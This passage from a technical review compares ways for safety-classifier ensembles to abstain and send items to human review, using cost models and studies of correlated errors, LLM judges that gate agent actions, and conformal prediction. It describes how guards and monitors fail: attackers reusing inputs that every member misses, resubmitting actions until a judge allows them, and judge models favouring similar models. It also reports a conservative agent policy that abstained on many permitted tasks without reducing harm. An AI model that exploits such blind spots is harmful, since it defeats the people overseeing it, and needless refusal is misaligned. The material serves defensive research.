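*R*/*M* < *p* < 1 − *R*/*F*

The rule thus sends an item to review only when its probability falls within a middle band. Allowing the item has the lowest expected cost below that band, and blocking it has the lowest expected cost above. The band narrows from both sides as reviews become more expensive, and it disappears once *R*/*M* + *R*/*F* reaches 1. If a miss and a false positive each cost 1, an item can be worth reviewing only if a review costs less than 0.5.

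In the running example, *p* depends only on the number of flags. The table uses a loss of 1 for a false positive and 0.3 for a review.

| Flags | Probability that the item is harmful | Expected cost of blocking | Review is the cheapest option if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1.00 | about 3,200 |
| 1 | 0.7% | 0.99 | about 42 |
| 2 | 35% | 0.65 | about 0.85 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.02 | never |

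At this loss per review, an item with three flags should never go to review, because blocking it has an expected loss of only 0.02. An item with two flags should almost always go to review. An item with one flag should go only if a miss is more than about 42 times as bad as a false positive. The full three-way policy therefore has the lowest expected loss when that ratio is between about 42 and 3,200. When the ratio is between about 0.85 and 42, the operator should abstain only on items with two flags. Above 3,200, even items with no flags would deserve review, so reviewers would have to read nearly the whole stream.

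The next table adds up the costs of errors and reviews over all 10,000 items for two values of a miss.

| Policy | Total cost if a miss costs 10 | Total cost if a miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Any-flag rule | 1,420 | 1,492 |
| Majority rule | 176 | 1,112 |
| Unanimous-flag rule | 489 | 4,881 |
| Abstain on two flags only | 138 | 1,074 |
| Abstain on every split | 447 | 519 |

Abstaining on every split produces more than twice the loss of a majority rule without review if a miss counts as a loss of 10, but by far the lowest loss of any policy if a miss counts as 100. An operator who abstains because it seems cautious, without estimating the loss from a miss, could be choosing a policy that is much better or much worse than majority rule.

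The threshold of 42 also depends on the other assumptions. It rises to about 47 with the reviewer who misses 5% of harmful items and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones. The base rate has a much larger effect. If only 0.1% of items were harmful instead of 1%, a lone flag would be worth reviewing only if a miss cost more than about 420. An operator who copied a policy from a test set with many harmful items would therefore fill the queue with harmless ones. Operators who cannot assign a cost to a miss may instead set a limit on each error rate, as the procedure for class-conditional error limits does.

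### Comparing triggers at equal coverage

Chow's rule assumes the probability *p* is known. A real system has only proxies for it, such as the number of flags, a classifier's score, or disagreement between classifiers. Error rates on decided items alone do not show which proxy is best, because almost any sensible rule has a lower error rate if it abstains more often. For a fair comparison, every rule must abstain on the same number of items, so that the rules differ only in which items they choose.

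Lim and colleagues trained three copies of a defibrillator network on different mixtures of heart rhythms. One saw shockable and non-shockable rhythms equally often, one saw them in a ratio of 80 to 20, and one in a ratio of 20 to 80. The balanced network proposes a verdict, and the network biased towards that verdict has to confirm it, so each decision runs only two of the three networks. If the balanced network proposes a shock but even the network most biased towards a shock does not support it, the case for a shock is weak, and the system abstains.

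The researchers tested this cascade on recordings from 464 people, with two levels of interference from chest compressions and six kinds of added noise. They then made four other rules abstain on exactly as many segments. Three of these used only the balanced network, and the fourth used a vote among all three networks. Averaged over the twelve conditions, the error rates on the remaining segments were:

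| Rule for abstaining | Error rate on decided segments |
|---|---|
| Cascade: the biased network does not confirm | 3.57% |
| Confidence: the score is close to the decision threshold | 3.82% |
| Vote among the three networks | 4.01% |
| Margin or entropy of the balanced network's score | 4.23% |

The cascade had the lowest error rate in all twelve conditions. Its lead over the confidence rule is only 0.25 percentage points, partly because the system abstains so rarely that no rule could remove many errors. Under the weaker interference, it left 1.1% to 1.5% of segments undecided. Because the twelve conditions use the same people and the same recordings of chest compressions, Lim and colleagues treat the result as a consistent pattern and not as twelve independent confirmations.

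Plain voting did worse than abstaining based on a single network's distance from the threshold, even though it used the same three networks as the cascade. The paper describes the voting rule as abstaining when the networks reach no majority. But three networks choosing between two labels always reach a majority, so it is unclear how the rule chose which segments to abstain on, and the voting result deserves less weight than the others.

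The cascade's advantage suggests that it matters which member disagrees. A safety ensemble could use the same design with members that differ in strictness. If a strict guard flags nearly half of all harmless items, its flags add little evidence. But if that guard clears an item that a more balanced guard has flagged, the flag is probably a mistake or at least worth checking. Counting flags discards this information because it treats all members alike.

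### What a split vote adds to scores

If members return probabilities, an operator could use those instead of the votes to choose items for review. Leyva-Vazquez, Rumbaut Rangel and colleagues (2026), in *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection*, compared the two approaches on vibration recordings from machine bearings. Their ensemble averages the probabilities from a random forest, a gradient-boosted tree model and a logistic regression, and classifies each short segment as healthy or as one of three faults.

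In a severe test, the researchers trained the ensemble on bearings running at 600 and 800 revolutions per minute and tested it at 1,000, a speed not in its training data. It classified only 40.6% of segments correctly, fewer than it would have by always answering "normal". With so many errors, a good abstention signal could prevent many wrong answers.

To compare signals, the researchers ranked the segments from most to least certain under each one, then computed the error rate among the accepted segments as coverage rose from near zero to 100%. The area under the resulting curve is roughly the average of those error rates, so lower is better.

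| Signal | Area under the curve | Accuracy on the most certain half |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the averaged probabilities | 0.392 | 55.8% |
| Highest averaged probability | 0.405 | 53.4% |
| Gap between the top two classes | 0.422 | 50.3% |
| Share of members that vote against the ensemble's class | 0.445 | 52.1% |

Entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes, was the best of these four. Vote disagreement was the worst over the full range. A rule that combined the two, with thresholds chosen in hindsight on the test data, reduced the area by less than 0.0001 compared with entropy alone.

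A split vote was still informative by itself. The ensemble was wrong 28.7% of the time when all three members voted for its class, and 72.9% of the time when two did. But the vote can take only a few values. More than 70% of segments were disputed, and the size of the split did not help identify which of them were more likely to be wrong, since the error rate was slightly lower, at 66.9%, when only one member supported the ensemble's class. Abstaining on every dispute would have left 28% of segments decided, with no sensible way to choose which of the others to review first.

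Vote disagreement also adds little to entropy because entropy already contains a measure of disagreement. If P̄ is the average of the members' probability distributions P₁, …, Pₙ, then

H(P̄) = average of H(Pₘ) + average of KL(Pₘ ‖ P̄)

Here H is entropy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term is the members' own uncertainty. The second is zero when all members return the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge, so it captures differences that a vote cannot. For example, at a threshold of 0.5, two guards with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 produce a split vote although they nearly agree, while scores of 0.51 and 0.99 produce a unanimous one.

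Score-level disagreement can still be useful. In a later experiment, Leyva-Vazquez and colleagues trained one logistic regression on features of the signal over time and another on features of its frequencies. Using the divergence between the two models' probabilities to predict the first model's errors gave an area under the curve of 0.287, compared with 0.365 for that model's own entropy. When both models were given recordings from a different laboratory's bearings, the share of segments on which they agreed fell from 52.6% to 2.9%. The ensemble's entropy also fell, which would normally suggest greater certainty, even though the data were unfamiliar. Disagreement may therefore be a better warning when members use different features of an item. In the ensemble that gave the poor result, all three members received the same twelve numbers.

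The evidence is limited because the test segments overlap and come from only four recordings, and the researchers describe the second experiment as newer and less scrutinised. Results from bearings also may not carry over to harmful prompts. For safety ensembles, the main lesson is probably to use scores where members provide them. Where members return only verdicts, a split vote may be the only signal.

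### A conservative policy that gave up coverage for nothing

Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, tested a conservative policy on a task closer to AI safety. In a simulated company, a program chooses a tool call, such as reading a document, closing a support ticket or applying a customer discount, or does nothing. Some calls are unsafe even though the program has permission to make them, such as closing a ticket whose approval has lapsed.

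The ordinary version picks the call with the highest predicted value. The conservative version uses an ensemble of 48 decision trees and subtracts a penalty from the predicted value when the trees disagree. It abstains if the result does not exceed a threshold, and it also requires at least five earlier examples of the same kind of call in the same circumstances. The table shows results under noisy conditions, where information about approvals was wrong 15% of the time.

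| | Ordinary version | Conservative version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks on which it acted | 73.07% | 43.90% |
| Tasks completed successfully | 57.77% | 37.80% |
| Tasks with an unsafe outcome | 0.50% | 0.62% |
| Unsafe outcomes as a share of actions taken | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The last row is calculated by division from the other rows. The conservative version acted on far fewer tasks and completed a third fewer, but unsafe outcomes rose from about 50 to 62 in 10,000 tasks. With so few cases, the increase may be chance, but there is no sign of a benefit. A second pair of policies, trained by a different method, shows nearly the same pattern. Coverage fell from 74% to 43%, and unsafe outcomes rose from 0.81% to 0.88%.

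Li reports that disagreement among the trees does not reliably detect outdated approvals. This is expected, since every tree receives the same approval record. If the record is wrong, the trees can all make the same confident mistake, and the policy abstains on other tasks instead.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of disagreement, though. Li attributes much of the lost coverage to the requirement of five earlier examples, which excludes many unusual but harmless combinations. The tuning procedure could also set the policy's disagreement penalty to zero. The study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and its tasks are synthetic. It does show that an abstention rule can look cautious and give up a lot of coverage without targeting the errors that matter.

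In the same simulation, a simple alternative always used tools that themselves verify approvals and limits before changing anything. It had no unsafe outcomes and acted on 81% of tasks. It used more resources per success, and its overall score was lower than the ordinary version's but well above the conservative version's. If operators know which fact is likely to be wrong, checking it directly may be better than waiting for members to disagree.

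### Asking one judge three times

An operator with a single model can create something like a split vote by asking it the same question more than once. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) did this with language models that judge whether an AI agent may carry out a proposed action. Each judge reads the policy, the conversation and the proposed tool call, and answers "allow", "ask" or "block". They found that changing only the order of this evidence could change the answer.

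Their remedy is to show the judge the same evidence in three shuffled orders and accept its answer only if it is the same each time. Otherwise the gate abstains, and the system denies the action or refers it to a person. The researchers applied this rule to recorded answers on 98 proposed actions. For each action, they drew two sets of answers and counted a conflict when the sets led to different decisions. The table shows the share of actions with a conflict and, for gates that can abstain, the share on which they abstained.

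| Judge | One answer: conflicts | Majority of three: conflicts / abstentions | All three agree: conflicts / abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3% | 2% / 0% | 0% / 5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7% | 5% / 0% | 0% / 10% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 8% | 4% / 1% | 0% / 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26% | 17% / 1% | 1% / 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 28% / 1% | 1% / 57% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 39% | 28% / 1% | 2% / 57% |
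| Qwen3.5-9B | 47% | 28% / 10% | 1% / 65% |

Requiring three identical answers reduced conflicts to between 0% and 2% for every judge. The abstention rate ranged from 5% with the most stable judge to 65% with the least stable. Because an abstention never lets an action through on its own, an agent supervised by the least stable judge would have about two thirds of its proposed actions denied or referred to a person.

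For the three most stable judges, taking the majority of three answers is a reasonable compromise, with conflicts on 2% to 5% of proposals and almost no abstentions. It helps the other four much less. The stable judges rarely changed their answers, but every change was a serious one, between allowing and blocking the action. For three of the weaker judges, most changes were between "allow" and "ask".

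The shuffled orders have to stay the same when someone resubmits a request. If the orders changed each time, a requester could resubmit a harmful action until one set of three happened to produce "allow". Bounite and Iklassov therefore derive the orders from secret keys that the operator draws once.

These results measure only consistency, because the 98 proposals have no reference decisions. A judge that wrongly allowed the same action three times would count as a success. The three answers also come from one model, whose errors are likely to overlap more than those of separately built members. Asking again can reveal that a verdict depended on something irrelevant, such as document order, but not that the model makes the same mistake in every order.

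### Review helps when confidence ranks errors

Hu's *Safety-Flag* directly tests whether abstaining in content moderation sends the right items to review. Hu combined seven safety benchmarks into one set of about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, and asked six general-purpose language models to flag or pass each one. The main measure of confidence is the probability a model assigns to its chosen answer. Hu sent the half of the items with the lowest confidence to review and measured the error rate on the other half.

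| Model | Error rate with no review | Error rate on the half that stays automated | Share of all errors sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 62% |

The last column follows from the error rates. Sending a random half of the items to review would catch 50% of the errors, so OLMo's confidence is only slightly better than chance at finding them. With OLMo, one in four of the remaining verdicts would still be wrong after reviewers had read half the traffic. With Gemma, the same amount of review cuts the error rate on the remaining verdicts by about half.

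Overall accuracy and calibration do not show which models will benefit from review. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. OLMo had the lowest calibration error of the five models that Hu ranked, yet review reduced its error rate the least. It was still overconfident, though less so than the other four, and its confidence was a poor guide to which of its verdicts were correct.

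Chow's rule requires true probabilities, so calibration still matters. The six models' average confidence was 94%, but their accuracy was 74%. If a false positive carries a loss of 1 and a review a loss of 0.1, an item that is harmful with probability 94% should be blocked, but one that is harmful with probability 74% should go to review. An operator who relied on the stated confidence would therefore block items that should be reviewed. Hu corrected much of this overconfidence by rescaling each model's scores with a single fitted number, which reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Rescaling can improve the decision about how many items to review, but it doesn't change their order, so a fixed number of reviews will go to the same items as before.

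Hu also measured confidence by the agreement among five answers sampled from the same model, and found it a weaker measure than the probability of the chosen answer. This fits the bearing-fault results, where votes did worse than the scores they were based on, although five answers from one model are not the same as answers from five ensemble members.

The choice of model can also conflict with the choice of review policy. Hu calculated which model would have the lowest weighted error total without review, for various base rates and weights on a miss. When 1% of content is harmful, OLMo has the lowest total even if a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm, because it rarely flags harmless items. Its errors are also the hardest to find by reviewing low-confidence verdicts, so an operator who plans to add a review queue should compare models with the queue in place.

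## When all members make the same mistake

The calculations for the running example so far assume that members make the same mistakes only by chance. When their misses overlap more than they would by chance, fewer harmful items produce a split vote, so a conservative policy prevents fewer misses.

### Joint misses and disagreement

Suppose two members have the same miss rate *m*, and let *J* be their joint miss rate, the share of harmful items that both miss. If their errors were independent, *J* would equal *m*². If they missed exactly the same items, *J* would equal *m*. The error correlation φ measures where *J* lies between these two values:

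φ = (*J* − *m*²) / (*m* − *m*²)

Solving for *J* gives

Joint miss rate = *m*² + φ*m*(1 − *m*)

Each member also misses a share *m* − *J* of harmful items that the other one flags. The members disagree on twice that share, so

Disagreement rate on harmful items = 2(*m* − *J*) = 2*m*(1 − *m*)(1 − φ)

The table applies both formulas to members that each miss 20% of harmful items.

| φ | Both members miss | Members disagree | Share of one member's misses that the other catches |
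|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 32.0% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 22.4% | 56% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 12.8% | 32% |
| 0.9 | 18.4% | 3.2% | 8% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |

The joint miss rate is also the miss rate of an any-flag rule over the two members. Adding the second member therefore lowers the miss rate by *m* − *J*, which is half the disagreement rate. For a given member miss rate, a conservative policy protects less when the members disagree less. Out of 100 harmful items, the second member prevents 16 misses when φ is 0 and about 6 when φ is 0.6.

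An operator cannot infer the joint miss rate from the disagreement rate, because accurate members also disagree rarely. Two members that disagree on 12.8% of harmful items might each miss 20% of them, with a correlation (φ) of 0.6 between their misses, so that both miss the same 13.6%. They might instead each miss 6.9% independently, so that both miss the same items only 0.5% of the time. A test that records no disagreement is ambiguous in the same way.

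Members rarely have equal miss rates. Alotaibi and Ahmed use the general formula, in which the miss rates are *m*₁ and *m*₂:

Joint miss rate = *m*₁*m*₂ + φ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

φ cannot reach 1 unless the two members' miss rates are equal, so it can be moderate even when one member misses everything the other misses. Suppose one member misses 20% of harmful items and the other misses 50%, including everything the first one misses. The weaker member then adds nothing to an any-flag rule, yet φ is only 0.5.

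With three members, pairwise correlations do not fully determine how often all three miss the same item. If each misses 20% and φ is 0.6 for every pair, the any-flag rule's miss rate can lie anywhere between 7.2% and 13.6%, compared with 0.8% under independence. In the running example, that means 7 to 14 missed items instead of fewer than one. The majority rule's miss rate can lie between 13.6% and 26.4%. At the upper end, whenever one member misses an item, at least one other misses it too, and the majority rule does worse than a single member.

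Correlation among errors on harmless items, by contrast, helps a conservative policy by reducing the number of harmless items it blocks. If two members each have a 5% false positive rate, an any-flag rule over them blocks 9.75% of harmless items when φ is 0 and 6.9% when φ is 0.6. If φ were the same for harmful and harmless items, raising it would reduce the second member's additional blocks of both in the same proportion. In the running example's stream, that member would block about 29 additional harmless items for each additional harmful one at any φ below 1.

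The two correlations can differ, though. Members might miss the same unusual attacks but flag different harmless items. With φ at 0.6 on harmful items and 0 on harmless ones, the second member would block about 73 harmless items for each additional harmful item it catches.

### Two intrusion classifiers with overlapping errors

McDonnell and colleagues measured this kind of overlap in ARAT, their system for sorting network intrusion alerts by severity. One of its two members is a random forest, which combines the votes of 500 decision trees. The other is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a record according to the five most similar records in its training data. Both members use the same 30 features and were trained on the same 175,341 records.

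The researchers tested ARAT on 82,332 records from UNSW-NB15, a public dataset that mixes real normal traffic with synthetic attacks. Each record has one of four severity levels: normal, low, medium or high. An under-prediction assigns a level below the true one, similar to a miss, and an over-prediction assigns a level above it, similar to a false positive.

The random forest gave the wrong level for 19.3% of records and the nearest-neighbour classifier for 19.7%. Independent members with these error rates would both be wrong on 3.8% of records. In the test, both were wrong on 13.4%, and the correlation between their errors (φ) was 0.612. The formula for unequal rates gives the same 13.4%: 0.038 + 0.612 × 0.157 = 0.134.

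This φ pools all four levels, so it is not quite the quantity in the formulas for harmful items. If both members mislabel normal traffic more often than medium-severity attacks, their errors will be correlated across the whole dataset even if they are independent within each level. Some of the overlap could come from such differences in error rate between levels.

When the members disagree, ARAT chooses the more severe label. Even when both members label a record normal, it flags the record for an analyst if their averaged probabilities are uncertain. The table compares these steps with simply averaging the members' probabilities. The over-prediction rates are 100% minus the rates of correct labels and under-predictions.

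| System | Correct level | Under-predictions | Over-predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two members' probabilities | 80.8% | 4.80% | 14.4% |
| More severe label on disagreement | 79.4% | 2.18% | 18.5% |
| The same, plus the check on unanimous "normal" votes | 73.6% | 1.70% | 24.7% |
| CatBoost, a single classifier | 79.5% | 2.13% | 18.4% |

Choosing the more severe label added about 1.6 over-predictions for each under-prediction it removed. The check on unanimous votes removed far fewer under-predictions and added about 13 over-predictions for each one it removed.

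The last row weakens the case for the ensemble. CatBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, had almost the same error rates on its own as the two members had with the conservative override. It also recognised 96.2% of the high-severity records, compared with 74.4% for ARAT. McDonnell and colleagues reply that CatBoost provides no queue for human review and no way to detect correlated failures. Even so, an operator considering a conservative ensemble should compare it with a single classifier trained to avoid the more harmful error.

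### How to read the 90.6% figure

After the conservative override, 1,793 under-predictions remained, and the members had given the same label in 1,625 of them (90.6%). The override had already removed most of the under-predictions on which members disagreed, so those that remained were bound to be mostly unanimous. McDonnell and colleagues nevertheless present the 90.6% figure as evidence that monitoring based on disagreement cannot detect most dangerous failures.

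Before the override, unanimous errors made up a much smaller share of the under-predictions, 41%. Averaging the members' probabilities produced under-predictions on 4.80% of 82,332 records, or about 3,952. These include the same 1,625 unanimous errors, because averaging cannot change a label that both members chose. The members disagreed on the other 2,327 or so, and the override corrected all but 168 of them. This matches the paper's statement that the override eliminates 92.8% of the under-predictions that occur under disagreement.

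If there are only two labels, an any-flag rule misses an item only when every member misses it, so all its misses are unanimous even when the members are independent. A high share of unanimous errors after a conservative override therefore isn't evidence of correlation. The comparison between 13.4% and 3.8% is more informative because it shows how much more often both members were wrong than expected by chance.

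The 1,625 unanimous errors are still a serious problem. They make up about 2% of all records, and no policy based only on whether the two labels differ could detect them.

### Improving or replacing a member

Improving one member can reduce the value of a disagreement policy if that member then makes fewer errors but shares more of them with the other members. McDonnell and colleagues tested this by comparing a lighter random forest with a heavier one on two datasets. The second has a test set of 20,354 hospital patients with diabetes, and the task is to predict whether each patient will return within 30 days, later or not at all.

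| | Intrusion, lighter forest | Intrusion, heavier forest | Diabetes, lighter forest | Diabetes, heavier forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest's accuracy | 80.27% | 80.74% | 48.32% | 48.72% |
| Error correlation φ | 0.584 | 0.612 | 0.279 | 0.283 |
| Disagreement between members | 15.31% | 13.75% | 45.31% | 44.97% |
| Under-predictions after the override | 1.83% | 2.18% | 13.70% | 13.83% |

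On both datasets, the more accurate forest disagreed less with the other member, and the ensemble made more under-predictions. McDonnell and colleagues conclude that disagreement becomes less useful as members improve, but the experiment supports this only weakly. On the intrusion data, the researchers also cut the features from 37 to 30, so the extra trees may not have caused the change. On the diabetes data, the changes are very small, and the 95% confidence interval for the heavier forest's φ (0.270 to 0.296) includes the lighter forest's value.

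Replacing a member had a larger effect. The researchers swapped the nearest-neighbour classifier for a support vector machine, which fits a boundary between classes. On the intrusion data, φ fell from 0.61 to 0.52 and disagreement rose from 13.75% to 23.07%. Under-predictions fell by 0.64 percentage points, but the share of correct labels fell from 79.35% to 72.92%, so over-predictions rose by about 7 points.

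On the diabetes data, the same replacement raised φ from 0.28 to 0.70. Disagreement fell from 45.0% to 21.4%, and under-predictions rose by 3.1 percentage points. The random forest and the support vector machine apparently made mistakes near the same boundary, even though they are different kinds of model.

McDonnell and colleagues therefore distinguish ordinary disagreement from productive disagreement, in which one member is wrong and the conservative choice replaces its label with a safer one. They recommend measuring φ and the rate of productive disagreement for each candidate pair before deployment, because an operator cannot infer either from the members' designs.

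The paper acknowledges that its evidence comes from two simple classifiers and two datasets of tabular records. It does not compare ARAT with systems that learn how to combine their members. Neither dataset contains prompts or model responses, so the overlap may be much larger or smaller for safety classifiers.

### How widely language models share errors

Many members of safety ensembles are language models, which often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

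| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same company, had the same base architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even after the researchers accounted for these factors. On Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

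These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while φ depends on how often both are wrong on the same question. For classifiers with only two labels, the percentage would always be 100. The leaderboard results show that the models have something in common, but they don't give a joint miss rate for safety classifiers.

Kim and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to a flag decision. They had 20 language models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently and at random, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably a poor fit for the job, so this figure includes correct agreement as well as shared errors.

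A measure that adjusts for accuracy separates the two more clearly. Let *c* be the share of items on which two models are both right or both wrong, and let *e* be the share expected if their errors were independent. The measure, called error consistency, is

(*c* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Two models that are each right 80% of the time would match on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of items by chance. If they match on 87.2%, error consistency is 0.192 / 0.32 = 0.6. When two members have equal error rates, as here, error consistency equals φ.

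*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extended this measure to multiple-choice questions. Its version, CAPA, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to each option. Like Kim and colleagues, Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Both papers date from 2025 and neither tested safety classification, so they cannot show how strongly current guards' errors are correlated.

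Similarity also distorts evaluation when one model judges another. Goel and colleagues asked nine judge models to mark written answers from 39 models as right or wrong without seeing the correct answer. The judges favoured models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%. An operator who uses a language model to label test items for an ensemble of related models may therefore underestimate the ensemble's errors.

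Faulty labels can also make models appear to share an error. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 tested models incorrectly answered 160 of the about 12,000 questions in a benchmark. On seven of these 160, at least 36 models chose the same answer, in some cases because the question was flawed.

A small number of bad labels can raise φ considerably. Suppose two independent members each have a 5% miss rate and a 5% false positive rate, but 5% of the test items labelled harmful are harmless. Both members will usually pass those items correctly, and the test will count each one as a joint miss. The measured φ would be about 0.45, although the members' real errors are independent. Operators should therefore check the labels of unanimous misses before concluding that the members share a weakness.

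### Unanimous failures in three-model ensembles

In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 200 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 language models and combined some of the models into four majority-vote ensembles of three. They counted synchronized failures, in which all three members of an ensemble chose the same wrong option.

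With no reference material, the ensembles had synchronized failures on 5.9% of questions on average. The average error rate across all 34 models was 26.5%. Three independent models with that error rate would all be wrong on 1.9% of questions, and they would all choose the same wrong option on even fewer.

Combining models from different companies did not prevent these failures. An ensemble of large models from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek had synchronized failures on 7.0% of questions, close to the 7.5% for an ensemble of three Qwen models of different sizes. When the researchers gave every member the same text retrieved from a radiology reference site, the mixed ensemble's total errors fell from 14.5% to 13.0%, but its synchronized failures rose to 9.0%. More than two thirds of its remaining errors were unanimous. The rise is only four questions and could be chance, though giving all members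 the same evidence could plausibly make them fail together.

On average, the ensembles did not improve on their best member in accuracy or in any of the study's safety measures. Errors clustered on certain questions. All 34 models got one question wrong, and on each of the 15 most hazardous questions, more than half of the models chose an answer that could lead to serious harm or mismanagement. Adding another model from the same panel would probably not help much on such questions.

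Better evidence helped much more than voting. When clinicians wrote a short explanation supporting the correct answer, the average error rate of the 34 models fell from 26.5% to 5.9%. This is an upper limit rather than a practical method, because the clinicians knew the answer. The mixed ensemble's synchronized failures were only 2.0% even when the same explanations included a distracting sentence.

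### Inputs chosen by an adversary

Miss rates and φ measured on ordinary traffic do not carry over to an attack, because they are averages over that traffic. An attacker looks for inputs that every member misses and can reuse one that works. Such inputs may make up most of what a determined attacker sends, even if they are extremely rare in ordinary traffic.

They may not carry over from one attack to another either. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, the guard model let through 3% of attempts by one simulated adversary and 19% by another that had a much smaller search budget. Estimates that combined the results of separately tested safeguards also understated how often attacks on the full system succeeded, in every comparison precise enough to show a difference.

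### Looking for doubt behind a unanimous vote

Members can agree on a label even when their scores show uncertainty. When both members label a record normal, ARAT's second safeguard calculates the entropy of their averaged probabilities and flags the record if the entropy exceeds 0.10. The researchers chose this threshold so that the check would flag 6.79% of all records, which they considered a plausible workload for analysts.

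Both members labelled 25,642 records normal, but 448 of them were attacks. According to McDonnell and colleagues, the check caught all 448. It flagged 5,590 records, so an analyst would have to read about 12 flagged records to find each attack. The check does not examine unanimous "low" or "medium" votes, so it could not catch the other 1,177 unanimous under-predictions.

According to the paper, ARAT's final under-prediction rate of 1.70% assumes that analysts resolve every flagged record correctly. But the published counts fit a system that moves each flagged record from normal to low without further review. This would correct about 395 of the 448 attacks and turn about 5,140 normal records into over-predictions, which matches the final rates of 1.70% and 24.7%. With perfect analysts, the under-prediction rate would fall to about 1.63%, and the over-prediction rate would stay at 18.5%.

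Checks of this kind work only when members are less certain about their shared errors than about their correct answers, and the clinical models often weren't. Wind and colleagues measured confidence by how consistently a model answered when asked the same question repeatedly. Without reference material, average confidence was 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on wrong answers that could cause serious harm.

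### Conformal sets

Conformal prediction uses examples with known answers to decide how much uncertainty should trigger a review. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, applied it to three language models that debated multiple-choice questions over four rounds. In each round, every model assigned a probability to each option after reading a summary of the others' previous answers. The method then has three steps:

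1. Average the three models' probabilities for each option.
2. On questions with known answers, find a probability cut-off that the correct option meets at least 95% of the time.
3. For a new question, keep every option that meets the cut-off. Act if exactly one option remains, and otherwise send the question to a person.

If new questions resemble the calibration questions, the retained set will contain the correct answer at least 95% of the time on average. The rate can be lower within a single subject or among questions where only one option remains.

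The researchers tested the method on 4,158 questions in eight subjects. After the final round, the models agreed unanimously on the right answer to 3,434 questions and on a wrong answer to 586. The conformal sets contained more than one option for 81.9% of the wrong unanimous answers, but also for 31.9% of the right ones. Sending every unanimous answer with more than one option in its set to review would reduce the error rate among the remaining unanimous answers from 14.6% to about 4.3%, but would also send about 1,095 correct answers to review.

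The results varied greatly by subject. In physics, the method intercepted 70.7% of wrong unanimous answers and only 8.4% of right ones. In mathematics, it intercepted just 11.4% of the wrong answers. In law, it intercepted 97.5% of the wrong answers but also 95.9% of the right ones, so it sent nearly all of them to review and barely distinguished right from wrong.

A simple threshold did almost as well overall. Reviewing every answer with an averaged probability below 0.95 would catch 79.4% of the wrong unanimous answers and 26.8% of the right ones. The researchers say the distinct advantages of conformal sets are the guarantee and the short list of plausible options for the reviewer. That list is of little use with a two-label safety classifier, since a set containing both "harmful" and "harmless" shows only that the ensemble is unsure.

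Because harmful content is rare, a check on unanimous verdicts can send many harmless items to review for each harmful one it catches. In the running example, two members with φ at 0.6 for both classes would both pass about 9,217 harmless items and 14 harmful ones. If a check intercepted errors and correct verdicts at the same rates as the conformal method did, it would send about 2,940 of the harmless items to review and catch 11 of the harmful ones, or about 264 harmless items for each catch. The conformal method's test questions were much more favourable because about one in seven unanimous answers was wrong.

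The debate also removed useful disagreement. Of the 586 wrong unanimous answers, 469 began as split votes, and the models converged on the wrong answer as they read each other's responses. An operator who sent the initial splits to review would have caught those 469 errors without conformal prediction, but would have had to review 1,963 questions, nearly half of the total. Still, an ensemble whose members exchange views should record each member's verdict before the exchange.

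### Testing how consensus formed

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) presents ProbeGuard, which examines the reasons behind a unanimous answer and challenges them with new evidence. ProbeGuard is designed for a medical question-answering system that samples eight answers from a single language model, so they are more like repeated answers from one judge than votes from separate members. If the answers differ, the system retrieves relevant documents and asks again, for up to eight rounds.

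On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the eight answers were unanimous in the first round for 746 questions and wrong on 100 of them. On a much harder benchmark, 79.0% of first-round unanimous answers were wrong. The error rate on MedQA was higher when agreement took longer, rising from 13.4% for agreement in the first round to 58.2% for agreement in the fourth. In later rounds, the prompt includes the model's earlier answers and an instruction to give a more certain reply, so some of this convergence may simply be compliance with the instruction.

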